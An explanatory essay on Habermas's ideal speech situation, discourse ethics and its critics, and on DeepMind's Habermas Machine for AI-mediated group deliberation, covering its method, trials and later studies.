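# Habermas's ideal speech situation and AI-mediated deliberation

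## What Habermas meant by the ideal speech situation

The ideal speech situation is a set of conditions under which only the better argument would decide a disagreement. Anyone with something to contribute could join in, everyone would have an equal chance to speak, speakers would mean what they said, and nobody would pressure anyone else to give way. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas introduced the idea in the early 1970s. He knew that real discussions rarely look like this, but he claimed that people who argue in earnest must still assume theirs comes close enough, because otherwise they would have no reason to trust its result. The idea shaped his moral philosophy and, less directly, his theory of democracy. In 2024, Google DeepMind named the Habermas Machine, an AI system for finding common ground in divided groups, after him.

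Habermas was born in 1929 and died on 14 March 2026. As a teenager he learned of the Nazi atrocities from the Nuremberg trials, and he spent his career asking how a society can govern itself through reasoned argument. In *Habermas's Legacy* (Logos, 2026), the philosopher Gordon Finlayson counts around forty published volumes that Habermas wrote between his mid-twenties and mid-nineties.

People can agree out of fear, fatigue or deference, or because someone has lied to them, and such agreement is no evidence that they are right. Yet people routinely assume that they can tell a reasoned agreement from a merely accidental one. Habermas built the ideal speech situation as a model of what that assumption involves, as the translator Barbara Fultner explains in her introduction to Habermas (2001), the English edition of his 1971 Princeton lectures. The lectures contain an early version of the model.

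### Claims, reasons and two ways of getting a yes

In a family argument about whether the voting age should be 16, Lena tells her uncle Karl, who is against it, that sixteen-year-olds with jobs pay tax, so it is wrong to deny them a vote. On Habermas's account, she has made three validity claims, which are things a speaker implicitly vouches for in saying something. She claims that her facts are true, that the norm she appeals to is right, and that she is sincere. Karl can object to each claim. He could say that few sixteen-year-olds earn enough to pay income tax, that paying tax is not what entitles a person to vote, since many resident foreigners pay it and cannot vote, or that Lena only wants more votes for her party.

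A claim is valid in Habermas's sense if it deserves acceptance for good reasons, whereas in logic "validity" describes an inference that preserves truth. Truth and rightness are open to argument, but Karl can test Lena's sincerity only by watching what she does, for instance whether she loses interest in the cause once polls show that teenagers favour a rival party. The 1971 lectures had a fourth claim, intelligibility, which Habermas had dropped by the time of his main work, *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981).

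Habermas's case for a threefold scheme is weaker than he suggested. He argued that a hearer can always reject an utterance from three points of view, but a hearer can also reject it for being too loud or badly put. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* treats the scheme as an assumption the theory depends on, and judges his argument for it to be circular. This matters little for the voting-age dispute, because people plainly contest facts, norms and motives, whether or not the list is complete.

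Lena can try to win Karl over in two ways. If she gives him reasons and lets him accept or reject them, she engages in communicative action, in which people coordinate what they do by reaching an understanding. If she offers to mend his roof in return for signing her petition, she engages in strategic action, which treats another person's responses as means to one's own success. Karl may well sign, but the roof has nothing to do with whether sixteen-year-olds should vote. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas*, a strategic actor enters a conversation with a fixed objective, while someone acting communicatively is open to seeing her own aims differently in the light of a better argument. Habermas did not condemn strategic action, which markets depend on and their participants expect.

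Habermas held that the strategic use of language is parasitic on communicative action, the use of language to reach understanding. If Lena hides her party's interest behind talk of fairness, the trick works only because Karl takes her to be offering honest reasons. Habermas drew his conclusion from cases like this, but most commentators think he failed to prove it in general, partly because he defined his terms in a way that nearly assumed it. The philosopher Joseph Heath has defended a similar conclusion with a different argument.

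Much everyday talk rests on claims that nobody disputes. When quick clarification cannot settle a dispute, the speakers may turn to what Habermas called discourse, a form of argument in which they test the disputed claim by reasons alone. If Lena and Karl stop trading slogans and start asking what a right to vote is based on, they have moved into discourse. The ideal speech situation describes the conditions that discourse presupposes.

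### From equal chances to rules of argument

In the early 1970s Habermas stated those conditions as equal chances to perform speech acts, the things that people do by speaking. He distinguished four types, and the ideal speech situation gives every participant the same chance to use each of them:

- Communicative acts, such as asking and replying. Anyone may open a debate about the voting age and keep it going.
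- Constative acts, such as asserting and explaining. Anyone may put forward a claim, defend it or dispute it, so that no opinion is exempt from criticism.
- Expressive acts, which make feelings, wishes and intentions public. Anyone may say what the question means to them.
- Regulative acts, such as ordering, refusing, promising and demanding. Nobody may bind others by demands from which they are themselves exempt.

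Equal chances to ask and to assert concern the conversation itself, but the conditions on expressive and regulative acts extend to the life the speakers share outside it. If Karl pays Lena's rent, he can make demands on her that she cannot make on him, even if they get equal time to speak at the dinner table. This made the early version very demanding, since it implied requirements for how people would have to live before they could argue as equals.

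At this stage Habermas also used the ideal to explain truth. A statement was true, roughly, if everyone would agree to it under ideal conditions of argument. He later gave this up. As an older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* describes the change, whether sixteen-year-olds pay tax depends on the world, and even a perfectly conducted discussion does not make it true that they do. He kept the link with ideal agreement for moral rightness, since there is no separate realm of moral objects for a norm to match.

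In 1983 he restated the conditions as rules. He sorted the presuppositions of argument into three levels. The lowest consists of rules of logic, such as not contradicting oneself. Next come rules of procedure: assert only what you believe, and justify it on request or give a reason for declining. The third level protects the process of arguing from coercion and inequality, and for this level Habermas borrowed a set of rules from the legal philosopher Robert Alexy:

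1. Everyone who is able to speak and act may take part.
2. Everyone may question any assertion, introduce any assertion, and express their attitudes, desires and needs.
3. Nobody may use coercion, from inside the discussion or outside it, to stop a speaker from exercising these rights.

Habermas offered these rules as a sample and never published a complete list. On Lena and Karl's question about the voting age, the rules admit a sixteen-year-old to the argument because she can speak and act, whether or not the law lets her vote. Habermas treats having a say and having a vote as separate matters, both in this theory and in his later account of politics.

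In a still later version, from 2005, Habermas names four presuppositions as the most important: no one who could make a relevant contribution is excluded; all have an equal voice; participants are free to speak honestly, without deceiving others or themselves; and there is no coercion in the process. Ruling out self-deception makes the standard considerably more demanding, and a chairperson cannot observe it the way she can count speaking turns.

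### The principles D and U

Discourse ethics, the moral theory that Habermas developed from 1983 onwards, turns these conditions into a test for norms. It has two principles, which he labelled D and U.

Under the discourse principle (D), as Habermas worded it in 1983, a norm can claim to be valid only if everyone affected approves of it, or could, "in their capacity as participants in a practical discourse", that is, in an argument about what people ought to do. In *Between Facts and Norms* (1992), his main book on law and democracy, he extended D to every kind of action norm, legal as well as moral. In this version, a norm is valid only if "all possibly affected persons could agree" to it as participants in rational discourse.

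In 1983 Habermas's principle of universalisation (U) held that a norm is valid only if everyone affected can accept the consequences and side effects that its general observance is likely to have for the satisfaction of everyone's interests, and prefers these to those of the known alternatives. By 1996 he had made U a sufficient condition as well as a necessary one, so that a norm is valid if and only if everyone concerned could freely and jointly accept what its general observance would foreseeably mean for each individual's interests and "value-orientations".

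D specifies whose agreement counts and in what role they give it. On its own, it mainly rules out norms that could not win such agreement, and gives participants little guidance on what to weigh. U adds that guidance by directing them to consider how a norm affects each person. Habermas compared U to the principle of induction. Induction takes a scientist from particular observations to a general law, and U is meant to take people from their separate interests to a norm they can share. Under U, Karl cannot defend a voting age of 18 by saying that it suits older voters like himself. He could argue that every generation waits the same two years and then gets the same vote, which a sixteen-year-old might accept. Lena has to show that older voters could live with the side effects of the change.

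Habermas insisted that his universalization principle (U) requires a real conversation. Immanuel Kant had asked each person to consider alone whether a maxim could be a universal law. Habermas wanted people to submit their maxims to one another, because he thought nobody in a plural society can safely judge for everyone else. But nobody can talk with everyone affected by a norm, a group that may include people not yet born. He therefore allowed participants to argue on behalf of absent people by imagining their point of view. As the current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out, this makes it hard to distinguish Habermas's dialogue from Kant's solitary reflection.

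The support for U is also weaker than Habermas first hoped. In 1983 he intended to derive it from the rules of argument and a modest idea of what justifying a norm involves. None of his critics thinks the derivation works, and William Rehg may be the only one of his followers who does. Habermas later presented U only as the best available hypothesis about what people are doing when they justify moral norms.

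### Can anyone argue against the rules?

The rules of argument might be binding even if U does not follow from them. Habermas's case for this starts from the claim that modern societies have nothing that could replace language as a way of coordinating action. People who coordinate through language raise validity claims, and raising a claim commits them to backing it with reasons if challenged. When they give reasons to convince someone, they presuppose the rules that separate convincing from other ways of getting agreement. Anyone who takes part in these practices has therefore already accepted the rules.

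The test for whether a rule belongs on the list is performative contradiction, a clash between what someone says and what they must assume in order to say it. The standard example is "It is raining but I don't believe it," which could be true but which nobody can sincerely assert. Karl runs into the same problem if he reports, "We kept the teenagers out of the hall, and so we convinced ourselves that the case for a lower voting age is unsound." Excluding the teenagers may have produced unanimity, but it undercuts his use of "convinced", because the word implies that the other side's reasons had a hearing. Anyone who tries to argue Karl out of this verdict will end up offering him reasons and inviting his objections.

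This argument works well against a person who is arguing in earnest. It shows that some rules of debate are necessary, not extras that a fair-minded chairperson adds. It does much less against a person who does not care to argue, because Karl can change the subject or outvote Lena without contradicting himself. Habermas would answer that Karl cannot opt out of communication altogether, since he has to live with other people. That is true, but Karl can live with other people and still refuse to discuss the voting age with them.

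A second gap is between arguing and acting. Karl must let Lena speak while they argue, but it does not follow that he must treat her as an equal afterward. Habermas accepted much of this criticism. His colleague Karl-Otto Apel had tried to derive an ultimate justification of morality from the presuppositions of communication. Habermas came to hold that performative contradiction only identifies the rules of argument and does not justify them, and that no substantive moral norm follows directly from those rules.

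Raymond Geuss (2019) rejects even the test in *The last nineteenth century German philosopher*, a reply on the Verso Books website to critics of his earlier essay for Habermas's ninetieth birthday. Defenders of Habermas often point out that "I am not now speaking English" is false whenever someone says it. Geuss imagines a spy who has agreed with a handler to use that sentence as a code for being in danger. When the spy is in danger, the sentence is true. The example proves little by itself, because the code gives the sentence a new meaning and the original assertion remains self-defeating. But it does show that the contradiction arises only within a fixed set of conventions. Geuss's larger complaint is that Habermas had no right to assume that the conventions of argument are permanently fixed.

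### A presupposition, and three attacks on it

In the first volume of *The Theory of Communicative Action* (p. 42), Habermas wrote that participants in discourse have to assume they satisfy the conditions of an ideal speech situation to a sufficient degree, an assumption he called "often counterfactual". They must also assume that reasoned agreement is possible "in principle", by which he meant "if only the argumentation could be conducted openly enough and continued long enough". The blog post *AI system named "Habermas Machine"* (2024) quotes this passage to counter a looser reading of Habermas.

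This describes what people take for granted when they argue, which is a narrower claim than a prediction that they will agree. It applies only to disputes about whether a statement is true, whether a norm is right, or what an expression means. Lena and Karl can suppose that enough open argument would settle whether working teenagers pay tax, without expecting to settle it that night.

Albrecht Wellmer, a philosopher who had worked with Habermas, argued in *Ethik und Dialog* (1986) that the ideal makes no sense as a goal. In his view, people talk because they are finite. They see things from different perspectives, misread one another and run out of time. A community that had removed every obstacle to understanding would have nothing left to say, so achieving the ideal would end the communication it is supposed to guide.

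Habermas later gave up the idea Wellmer attacked. According to the older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, he came to find the phrase "ideal speech situation" too thing-like because it suggests a state of affairs that real discussions should approach. He spoke instead of presuppositions that work as checks. People may regard a result as reasonable so long as scrutiny turns up no obvious exclusion, suppressed argument or manipulation. If the organiser of a debate on the voting age turns out to have withheld a study of young voters, the participants have grounds to reopen the question, and they don't need to imagine a perfect debate to see that. The revision answers Wellmer and supports the criticism of particular defects, but it provides no way to measure how close a discussion has come to the ideal.

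Michel Foucault, the French historian and philosopher of power, thought the idea utopian. In a 1984 interview, he doubted that communication could ever be free of constraint and coercive effects. He held that power is present in all human relations and is not evil in itself. He thought the task was to find rules and practices that keep domination to a minimum, and that dreaming of transparent communication does not help with this. In the voting-age debate, for example, one could say that schools, courts and psychologists have shaped what "mature enough to vote" means before the discussion begins.

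Habermas replied in *The Philosophical Discourse of Modernity* (1985) that a critic who treats every standard as an effect of power cannot explain why anyone should resist domination. *Reflections and Hypotheses on a Further Structural Transformation* (Habermas 2022) gives another reply, denying that deliberative politics is a remote ideal to hold up against a sordid reality. Citizens assume that their votes count equally and that officials are mostly honest. People act on these idealised assumptions, and trouble comes when institutions openly and persistently prove them false. This is a good answer to the charge that the ideal has no bearing on real life, but it does not resolve Foucault's worry about power that nobody notices. Habermas's own 1974 essay on distorted communication describes speakers who break the conditions of honest talk without knowing it, and he accepted that no one can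 certify that a discussion has met them.

Geuss's main objection is that Habermas needs to show more than that speakers make presuppositions. Geuss grants that they make all sorts. Someone who orders wine in Lille, for example, presupposes that the waiter knows French. But he considers this point trivial. To say something interesting, Habermas would have to show that certain presuppositions cannot change, that there are special grounds for making them, and that these grounds entitle him to hold others to them. Seyla Benhabib, a philosopher sympathetic to Habermas, defended him by saying that he merely analyses the presuppositions that speakers in fact make. Geuss answers that this is like stating the rules of chess. If one player ignores the rules, the other can say that this is no longer chess, but the player who ignored them may have more pressing concerns.

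A person can give up chess and lose little, but can hardly give up reasoned agreement with other people, and Habermas relied on that difference. It makes the presuppositions important but not unchangeable, as Habermas conceded when he described his account as a fallible reconstruction that later research could correct. Geuss is therefore right that the strong claim lacks proof. The weaker claim still has substance, because participants can use it to fault an agreement by a standard they have themselves invoked. For example, if Karl says that his side won the argument, Lena can hold him to what winning an argument involves.

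### Compromise, majorities and parliament

A debate about the voting age will not end in consensus in any real country, and Habermas's political theory does not require it to. *Between Facts and Norms* contains a separate principle for law, under which a statute is legitimate only if all citizens could assent to it in a legally constituted law-making process conducted by argument. The reasons that count are more varied than in moral discourse, since citizens weigh what is just, what is effective, and what kind of political community they want to be. Habermas never expected universal agreement on that last question.

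Habermas considered a fair compromise legitimate when interests or values conflict and no shared solution is in sight. To be fair, the arrangement must leave everyone better off than having none, and it must let no one free ride or put in more than they get out. Unlike parties to a consensus, who accept the result for the same reasons, parties to a compromise may each have their own. If Karl accepted a voting age of 16 for local elections to keep the peace, and Lena accepted it as a first step, they would have a compromise.

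Majority decisions are legitimate on similar terms. A vote interrupts a discussion that could continue and records where opinion stands. The losing side can accept the result for the time being because the vote followed argument and because it may win next time. In the 2022 essay (also included in his book of that year on the public sphere), Habermas wrote that majority decisions can be presumed more or less rational only where procedural rules secure this kind of deliberation. He found such rules in parliaments, courts and other state institutions.

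The public sphere, where citizens form opinions through the media and everyday talk, has a different role. It brings up problems and arguments and produces competing opinions, but it rarely makes binding decisions. Habermas wrote that consensus there is "in any case unattainable". He thought that participants who care about being right will argue harder and learn by contradicting one another. The only agreement he required was on the principles of the constitution, because without it a minority would have no reason to accept being outvoted. The Habermas Machine's developers credit him with the view that agreement will emerge in the public sphere once rational people deliberate under ideal conditions, and the 2024 blog post has good grounds for objecting to this. On his account, Lena and Karl's quarrel feeds into elections and then into a parliamentary vote. If parliament keeps the age at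 18, Lena has to obey the law but can go on saying that it is wrong.

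## How the Habermas Machine works and what its trials found

Developers usually fit a language model to human preferences by having people rate its answers and training it to produce more like the ones they rate highly. This works when the raters want much the same thing, as they do from a news summary. It works badly on a question like the voting age, because no answer that takes a side will satisfy both Lena and Karl, and an average of their ratings doesn't represent what either of them wants. Alignment, the task of making AI systems act on the values or intentions people want them to serve, therefore has to address whose preferences count when people disagree.

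Two years before the Habermas Machine, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a model to write statements that the members of a particular group could accept, rather than to please a typical user. They reported the work in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022).

### Combining preferences

The researchers recruited 3,211 people in the UK, put them in groups of four or five, and asked them political questions such as whether to renationalise the railways. Each person wrote a short opinion. A version of Chinchilla, a DeepMind large language model (LLM) with 70 billion parameters, produced 16 candidate statements from these opinions. A second model, the reward model, used a person's written opinion to predict how much that person would agree with a given candidate statement.

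The researchers then had to turn several predictions per candidate into a single score. Suppose that on a seven-point scale, statement X would get 7 from four people and 2 from the fifth, while statement Y would get 5 from everyone. A utilitarian rule ranks statements by their average score, so X wins by 6 to 5. A Rawlsian rule, after the philosopher John Rawls, ranks them by the least satisfied person's score, so Y wins by 5 to 2. Bakker and colleagues used a family of formulas with an adjustable number, α, that sets how much inequality counts against a statement. At α = 0 the formula gives the average, and as α grows it approaches the minimum. X still wins at α = 1, by about 5.4 to 5, but at α = 2 Y wins by 5 to about 4.7.

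The choice of rule made no reliable difference to the average rating or to the rating of the most dissatisfied member. The researchers noted that the utilitarian version already raised both. The null result does not settle the ethical question, because the rules can only lead to different choices if some candidates please most people but leave one dissatisfied, and there may have been few of those.

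Participants preferred the model's best candidate statement to the best opinion from another group member 65% of the time, although nobody had written those opinions with agreement in mind. In groups that started out divided, 40.8% of rounds produced a candidate that everyone at least somewhat agreed with. The researchers also left some people's opinions out without telling them. Those people agreed with the resulting statements about half a point less than the others did on the seven-point scale, but rated the statements' quality about the same. The model was therefore using the group's opinions, not just writing well.

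### From private opinions to a group statement

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, kept the two models but replaced the welfare formula with an election. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) explains that they did this because adding up scores assumes that strength of feeling is comparable between people and may reward those who exaggerate, whereas an election needs only each person's order of preference.

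If Lena, Karl and three other people used the machine to discuss the voting age, they would go through these steps:

1. Each person privately says how far they agree that the voting age should be 16, and writes a few sentences explaining why.
2. The generative model drafts candidate group statements from all five opinions.
3. The personalised reward model predicts, from each person's opinion, how that person would rank the candidates.
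4. A simulated election combines the predicted rankings and selects a winner.
5. The participants rank a shortlist of such winners themselves, and a second election picks the group statement.
6. Each person privately writes a critique of it. The machine drafts revised statements from the opinions, the first winner and the critiques, and the participants rank these too.
7. The participants choose between the first winner and the revised one, and state their own position again.

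The whole process takes about 15 minutes per question. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2024 version as having 16 candidates in each simulated election and a shortlist of four. Lena and Karl never communicate directly. Mediators call this caucus mediation, in which the mediator hears each party privately and then proposes a text.

The machine's statements can contain ideas that nobody in the group put forward. In one session on compulsory voting, reproduced in the LessWrong explainer *Habermas Machine*, the winning statement proposed that the government invest in non-coercive ways of raising turnout, which none of the participants had suggested. Four of the five ended up opposing fines for non-voters, and one still dissented.

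Both kinds of election use the Schulze method, which compares candidates two at a time. Suppose the candidates are A (vote at 16 in all elections), B (vote at 16 in local elections only) and C (keep the age at 18), and the five people rank them like this:

| Number of people | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A | B | C |
| 2 | C | B | A |
| 1 | B | A | C |

B beats A by 3–2, because the two C supporters and the one B supporter prefer it. B also beats C by 3–2, because the two A supporters and the B supporter prefer it. B therefore wins, although only one person ranked it first. If only first preferences had counted, A and C would have tied and B would have come last. Sometimes no candidate beats all the others, for instance when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. In that case, the Schulze method follows chains of victories from one candidate to another and judges each chain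 by its weakest victory. The designers chose this method partly because adding exact duplicates of a candidate does not change the result, which matters when a model can write the same statement many times.

The compromise in this example depends on the one person in the middle. If that person ranked A first, B second and C third, A would win both its contests by 3–2, even though two people put it last and everyone could accept B. Chooi and colleagues object that the method lets a slight majority override a minority, which is strange in a search for common ground. They propose giving a minority a veto in proportion to its size. Two people out of five are 40% of the group, so they could block any statement if they both ranked more than 60% of the alternatives above it. The two people who put A last rank two of the three statements above it, so they can block it. The other three can block C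 in the same way, which leaves only B.

In the designers' own tests, the simulated election contributed most to the statements' success. The reward model, a small version of Chinchilla trained on earlier participants' rankings, also predicted people's rankings better than the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro, which the researchers only prompted. The comparison shows the value of training on the task, but Gemini 1.5 Pro is now several generations old, so the result is weak evidence of how today's models would do.

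### The 2024 trials

The journal Science published the results in October 2024. In a series of experiments with 5,734 participants in the UK, Tessler and colleagues compared the machine with human mediators, its own first drafts and no mediation.

Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators by 56% to 44%, and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. The machine also wrote its statements in seconds, while the humans took minutes. But the human mediators were amateurs drawn from the same pool as the other participants, and they had no critique round in which to improve their statements. The result shows that the machine writes a somewhat more popular draft than an amateur does, which is useful when there would otherwise be no mediator. No one knows how it would compare with an experienced mediator.

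After the critique round, participants chose the revised statement over the initial one in 64–68% of cases. This preference remained after the researchers accounted for the extra time and effort participants had put in by then. Both statements came from the machine, so participants who chose the revised one may still have disliked it.

The designers' strongest evidence is that people changed their minds. Group agreement was measured as the gap between the two sides as a percentage of the group, so a 3–2 split scores 20, a 4–1 split scores 60 and a unanimous group scores 100. After using the machine, groups scored about 8 points higher on average. One person changing sides in a 3–2 group adds 40 points, so the average gain equals about one such switch in every five groups. In one cohort, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Groups whose members only read each other's opinions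 showed no such change, so learning what others thought does not by itself explain the convergence.

The machine itself may not have been essential to this convergence. Groups converged to a similar degree when a human mediator's statement won, which suggests that people were moved by having a common text to respond to, whoever wrote it. Majorities also grew more often than minorities did. Random changes of mind would tend to shrink majorities, because they have more members to lose, so something was drawing people towards the larger side. They may have found its arguments better or wanted to fit in. In surveys afterwards, participants almost never reported unwanted pressure to adopt a view. This is evidence against a wish to fit in but does not rule it out, since people do not always notice such pressure. Participants stated their new positions at the end of the session, so the figures do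 not show whether the changes lasted.

To see whether the statements simply repeated the majority's view, the researchers used text embeddings, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. They then worked out what mixture of the members' opinions best reproduced each winning statement. Minority opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the initial statements, roughly the minority's share of the group, and 0.36 in the revised ones, more than its share. This is good evidence that the machine did not ignore dissenters on average, though Chooi and colleagues point out that it does not guarantee this for any particular group. A statement could also resemble Karl's opinion without supporting it, for example by mentioning his worry about immature voters and then dismissing it.

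In 2023 the team also ran a virtual citizens' assembly, a form of minipublic (a small group that deliberates on behalf of a larger public). Its 200 members, demographically representative of the UK population, discussed nine questions in small groups. There was some evidence that opinion shifted across the assembly on five of the questions, with people in separate groups moving in the same direction. No political decision depended on the outcome, and the designers ask whether people would take part in good faith if a decision did depend on it.

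None of the experiments tested whether the statements were true. The designers deliberately left out fact-checking and concentrated on combining opinions fairly. If Lena wrote that most sixteen-year-olds pay income tax, the machine could repeat the error in the group statement, and five people might endorse it.

### Fishkin's trilemma

Tessler and colleagues, who designed the machine, argue in their 2026 paper that enabling fair and quick deliberation among far more people is a greater opportunity than outperforming human mediators in groups of five. They cite a public consultation on how the United States allocates donated kidneys, which took 20 years to produce a new formula that doctors and patient groups praised.

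They frame the problem with a trilemma from the political scientist James Fishkin. Political equality, mass participation and serious deliberation are all democratic goals, but arrangements that achieve two of them tend to fall short on the third. A referendum counts millions of votes equally but does not require anyone to think the issue through. Online forums let many people argue, but organised groups and people with time to spare can dominate. Fishkin's own deliberative polls give a representative sample balanced information and an equal chance to speak, but their cost keeps them small.

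AI mediation might ease the conflict because a machine can process more opinions than any human mediator. With 1,000 residents, the designers suggest, the machine could first find common ground at 100 virtual tables of ten people. It would then combine the 100 statements in ten clusters of ten, and finally combine the ten results. Residents could inspect the statement at each level and see what had happened to their view, which would be much harder if a model processed all 1,000 opinions at once. But if only one person at each table held a particular view, it could drop out of all 100 statements in the first round, and the later rounds would have no trace of it.

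Nobody has shown that the machine works at this scale. The designers warn that seeking the approval of a large group may yield short, bland statements, and that people will struggle to check whether a summary of 1,000 opinions contains invented ones. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) reports tests in which several other LLMs summarised 1,000 opinions at a time, on tariffs and on how AI changes life. Every model represented people who considered themselves a minority less well than the rest. The models wrote these summaries without a simulated election, which might have corrected some of the bias.

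On equality, the election gives designers an explicit rule that they can inspect and change, for example to give minorities more influence. But the rule is only as fair as the predictions it combines. If the reward model misjudges people who write in non-standard English, their simulated votes will be wrong. The designers propose letting participants see and correct the predictions.

The machine helps least with deliberation itself. The 2026 proposals for this go beyond what the team built, and include an AI that supplies reliable information and one that coaches people individually before they meet. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Revel, 2026) tested something close to the second idea with 1,173 Americans in 391 small groups. Some participants first talked to a chatbot that helped them organise their thoughts without steering them. On a standard index of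 discussion quality, their groups scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than groups with no reflection phase and 0.27 higher than groups whose members reflected unaided. These modest gains were largest where people disagreed. Because all the groups went on to hold a discussion, the study supports using AI to prepare people for a conversation, but does not show whether AI improves a procedure in which participants never talk to one another.

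### Replications and newer models

No independent team appears to have repeated the 2024 trials with new participants. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) reuses the virtual assembly's data, but only to compare ways of selecting representative opinions. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) comes closer to a repeat by testing a version of the machine's method in which Gemma 2, a small open Google model, writes the statements. This version scored worse on an automatic measure than a simpler method that generates several statements and keeps the best, and it did not clearly improve when given up to 50 candidates to choose from. The comparison casts some doubt on the value of the simulated election, but it does not overturn the designers' finding that people preferred the election's results, because no participants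 judged the statements.

The largest related trial with newer models also comes from Google DeepMind. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) asked 879 people in groups of three to divide real money among charities after five minutes of live chat. In the main experiment, Gemini 2.5 Flash facilitated some discussions, and others had no facilitator. The facilitator did not significantly increase agreement, but participants preferred having it. The reason they gave most often was that it made the discussion more inclusive, although measures of who took part did not improve. The facilitator also shifted allocations to some charities by up to 5.5 percentage points.

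This task differed from the one in 2024 because the facilitator joined a conversation, used no reward model and held no elections. The missing gain in agreement therefore does not contradict the earlier result. The gap between what people felt and what happened is more relevant, because much of the case for the Habermas Machine rests on participants' ratings. Tessler and colleagues did check for steering in 2024 and found no statistical link between bias in the statements and how people changed their minds.

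A smaller study, *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026), compared AI and human mediators in two-sided disputes. Talks broke down in 47% of cases with an AI mediator, 58% with a human one and 54% with none. Each condition had only 50 to 59 disputes, so these differences could easily be due to chance. The evidence that the AI mediator calmed people down was stronger, because negative emotion fell significantly after its messages but not after the human mediators' messages.

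Other developers want to reduce what participants have to do. *Habermolt* (2026) argues that people using the Habermas Machine must still read, write and come back as the discussion moves on, so human attention limits its size. In its design, AI representatives write and rank the statements on people's behalf, and the Schulze method again combines the rankings. In the 2024 trials, Lena could correct a bad prediction by ranking the four shortlisted statements herself. With a representative ranking for her, she would first have to notice the mistake.

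## Whether agreement is the right aim, and whose voices it leaves out

In the 2024 trials, a group scored higher the more its members agreed. Habermas expected disagreement to persist in politics and accepted fair compromises. But he also held that people who argue in earnest assume that enough open argument would bring them to agree. Some of his critics think this assumption does harm. Others object less to agreement than to the style of argument meant to produce it, because some people have had far more practice at arguing that way.

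### Lyotard and Mouffe against consensus

In *The Postmodern Condition* (1979), the French philosopher Jean-François Lyotard wrote that Habermas relies on two assumptions he cannot defend. The first is that all speakers could agree on rules that hold for every "language game", Ludwig Wittgenstein's term for a way of using words with its own rules. People judge a scientific report by whether it is true, a command by whether it is just and a technical proposal by whether it is efficient, and Lyotard saw no higher rule that covers them all. The second is that dialogue aims at consensus. Lyotard called consensus "a particular state of discussion, not its end", because he thought new ideas come from people who break with the accepted view.

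Lyotard made the point more precise in *The Differend* (1983). A differend is a conflict that nobody can judge fairly, because no rule of judgement applies to both sides' arguments. In one of his examples, a worker who takes an employer to a labour court has to speak of her work as something she sells. If her complaint is that people should not have to sell their work, she cannot make it there, and a settlement would hide the conflict.

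To answer Lyotard, Habermas would have to show that a person can always challenge the terms of a dispute from inside it. His rules let anyone question any assertion, including that work is a commodity. But this helps the worker only if the others recognise her objection as a reason, and Lyotard doubts that they will. Lyotard's position also has a gap, because he wanted to keep justice while giving up consensus, yet anyone who calls the labour court unjust is appealing to people outside it and expects them to see why. In the end he recommended local agreements that can be cancelled, which are closer to Habermas's fallible agreements than Lyotard's rhetoric suggests.

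The Belgian political theorist Chantal Mouffe argued in *Deliberative Democracy or Agonistic Pluralism?* (1999) that every consensus rests on power. She called consensus "a temporary result of a provisional hegemony" and said it always excludes someone. Hegemony here means that one group's view is taken as common sense. If most people treat 18 as the natural voting age, a seventeen-year-old who objects seems unreasonable before anyone hears her reasons. Mouffe thought no better procedure could remove this exclusion, because people form political identities by setting "us" against "them". She wanted democracy to turn enemies into adversaries, who fight each other's ideas but accept each other's right to defend them. She warned that if politics offers no such contest, people's passions will gather around causes that democracy cannot manage.

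Any decision rules out its alternatives, as keeping the voting age at 18 rules out 16, but the people who wanted those alternatives may still have been heard. A defender of Habermas can therefore grant Mouffe that every consensus excludes some option, and still use his conditions to ask whether it also silenced anyone. Mouffe would have to show that people whose option is rejected always go unheard, and her argument about identity makes this plausible only where people can't separate the option from who they are. She also expects political adversaries to share a commitment to liberty and equality while disputing what these mean, which is similar to the agreement on constitutional principles that Habermas asked for. In a 2007 reply, the political theorist Andrew Knops argued that Mouffe's model depends on the kind of reasoned agreement she rejects.

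Their remaining disagreement is a practical one about whether institutions should try to settle conflicts or keep them in public view. A machine built to find common ground serves the first aim.

### Fraser, Young and Sanders on unequal speakers

The American philosopher Nancy Fraser wanted to keep the idea of a public sphere but correct Habermas's early history of it. In his 1962 account, eighteenth-century citizens met in coffee houses and argued without regard to rank. Fraser replied in *Rethinking the Public Sphere* (1990) that talking as if they were equals does not make people equal. She cited research showing that men interrupt women more than the reverse, and that groups ignore what women say more often than what men say. Pretending that status differences don't exist makes these habits harder to point out.

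Fraser also argued that subordinated groups need publics of their own, which she called subaltern counterpublics. American feminists, for example, had their own journals, bookshops and conferences, where they coined terms such as "sexual harassment" and "date rape". These terms let them describe their experience to one another and then press the complaint on everyone else. This partly answers Lyotard, because it shows how people who first talk among themselves can turn a complaint that nobody recognises into a reason that others have to address.

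Iris Marion Young and Lynn Sanders, two American political theorists, focused on how people speak. In *Communication and the Other* (1996), Young argued that deliberation as usually practised rewards speech that is assertive, general and calm, and that listeners wrongly take calm for objectivity. Educated white men learn this style early. Other people may be more tentative or show anger, and so seem less reasonable even when they are right. Young wanted to add three other forms of communication to argument: greeting, in which people acknowledge one another before they disagree; rhetoric, which fits a message to its audience; and storytelling, which conveys what a situation is like for those in it.

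Sanders drew on studies of American juries in *Against Deliberation* (1997). Jurors have equal votes and a shared task, yet men and people with more education or higher-status jobs tend to talk more and to become foremen. She thought the least persuasive speakers are often those who were already disadvantaged, so calls for more deliberation may strengthen the people who dominate it. She proposed testimony as an alternative, in which people share their own perspectives with a wider public without having to find common ground first.

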